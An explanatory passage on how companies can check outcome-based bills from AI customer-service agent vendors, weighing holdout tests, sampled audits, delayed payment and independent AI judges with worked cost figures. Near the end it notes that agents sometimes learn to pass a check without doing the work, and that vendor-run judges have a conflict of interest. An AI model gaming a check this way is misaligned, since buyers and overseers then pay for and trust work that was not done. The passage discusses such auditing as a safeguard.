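On the example's assumptions, about 87 per cent of the holdout group would need an employee, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference would be accurate to within about 2.3 percentage points, which puts the monthly net saving between roughly $18,100 and $20,900. This comparison accounts for both customers who come back and those who would have helped themselves, and it doesn't depend on how anyone defines a resolution.

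The company gives up about $1,950 of savings by withholding the agent from those customers, who may also wait longer for an answer. The vendor loses around $663 in fees and may object. The test becomes harder once the company has cut its staff, because too few people are left to serve the holdout group properly. Spillovers like those at Taobao could also make the test understate the agent's benefit.

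Auditing a sample of billed cases avoids that sacrifice. An employee could take 400 of the 6,700 resolutions at random, read each conversation and check whether the customer made contact again. At five minutes each and $30 an hour, this would cost $1,000. If 15 per cent of the sample were unsolved, the share among all 6,700 would probably be between 11.5 and 18.5 per cent. The contract could then reduce the whole bill by the sample's failure rate, in this case by $995.

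Several vendors now give buyers the records they need for an audit. Zendesk (2026) added a table in May showing which tickets it had counted as resolutions, and Fin's buyers can open every conversation they paid for. Salesforce told Martin that it would supply full transcripts in a dispute, to verify that it had applied its rules correctly. The transcripts would show whether a customer had asked for a person, but not whether the customer's problem was solved. An audit also can't identify customers who would have managed without the agent, because their conversations look the same as other successful ones.

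Delaying part of the payment costs the least. The company can wait 30 days to pay and deduct the fees for customers who have returned by then. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, a month's delay on $6,633 costs the vendor about $55. Matching the person who used the chat with the one who phones three weeks later costs more and requires good customer records. The two sides also need a rule for customers who return about something else, or the vendor will lose fees for work it did well.

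The buyer could also have an outside firm check the cases, so that neither the vendor nor the buyer decides which ones count. Having people check all 6,700 at the audit's rate would cost $16,750, which is more than twice the invoice and would use up most of the net saving. An AI judge would be far cheaper, and Zendesk already uses one, but Zendesk both runs the judge and earns money when a conversation passes. An independent judge would remove that conflict of interest but would still make mistakes, and agents sometimes learn to pass a check without doing the work. The outside firm would have to compare the judge's verdicts with people's, and do so again whenever the agent changed. With a sample of 400 cases, each comparison would cost $1,000.

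These audits suit large buyers because the cost of a sample hardly depends on the size of the bill. A company with ten times as many conversations could still sample 400 cases, and checking them would cost only 1.5 per cent of its fees. A small shop with 200 conversations a month would pay Fin about $133 for 134 resolutions and couldn't justify a $1,000 audit. It could read all 134 conversations in about 11 hours for $335, or share an outside auditor with other small buyers if the vendor allowed access to their records.
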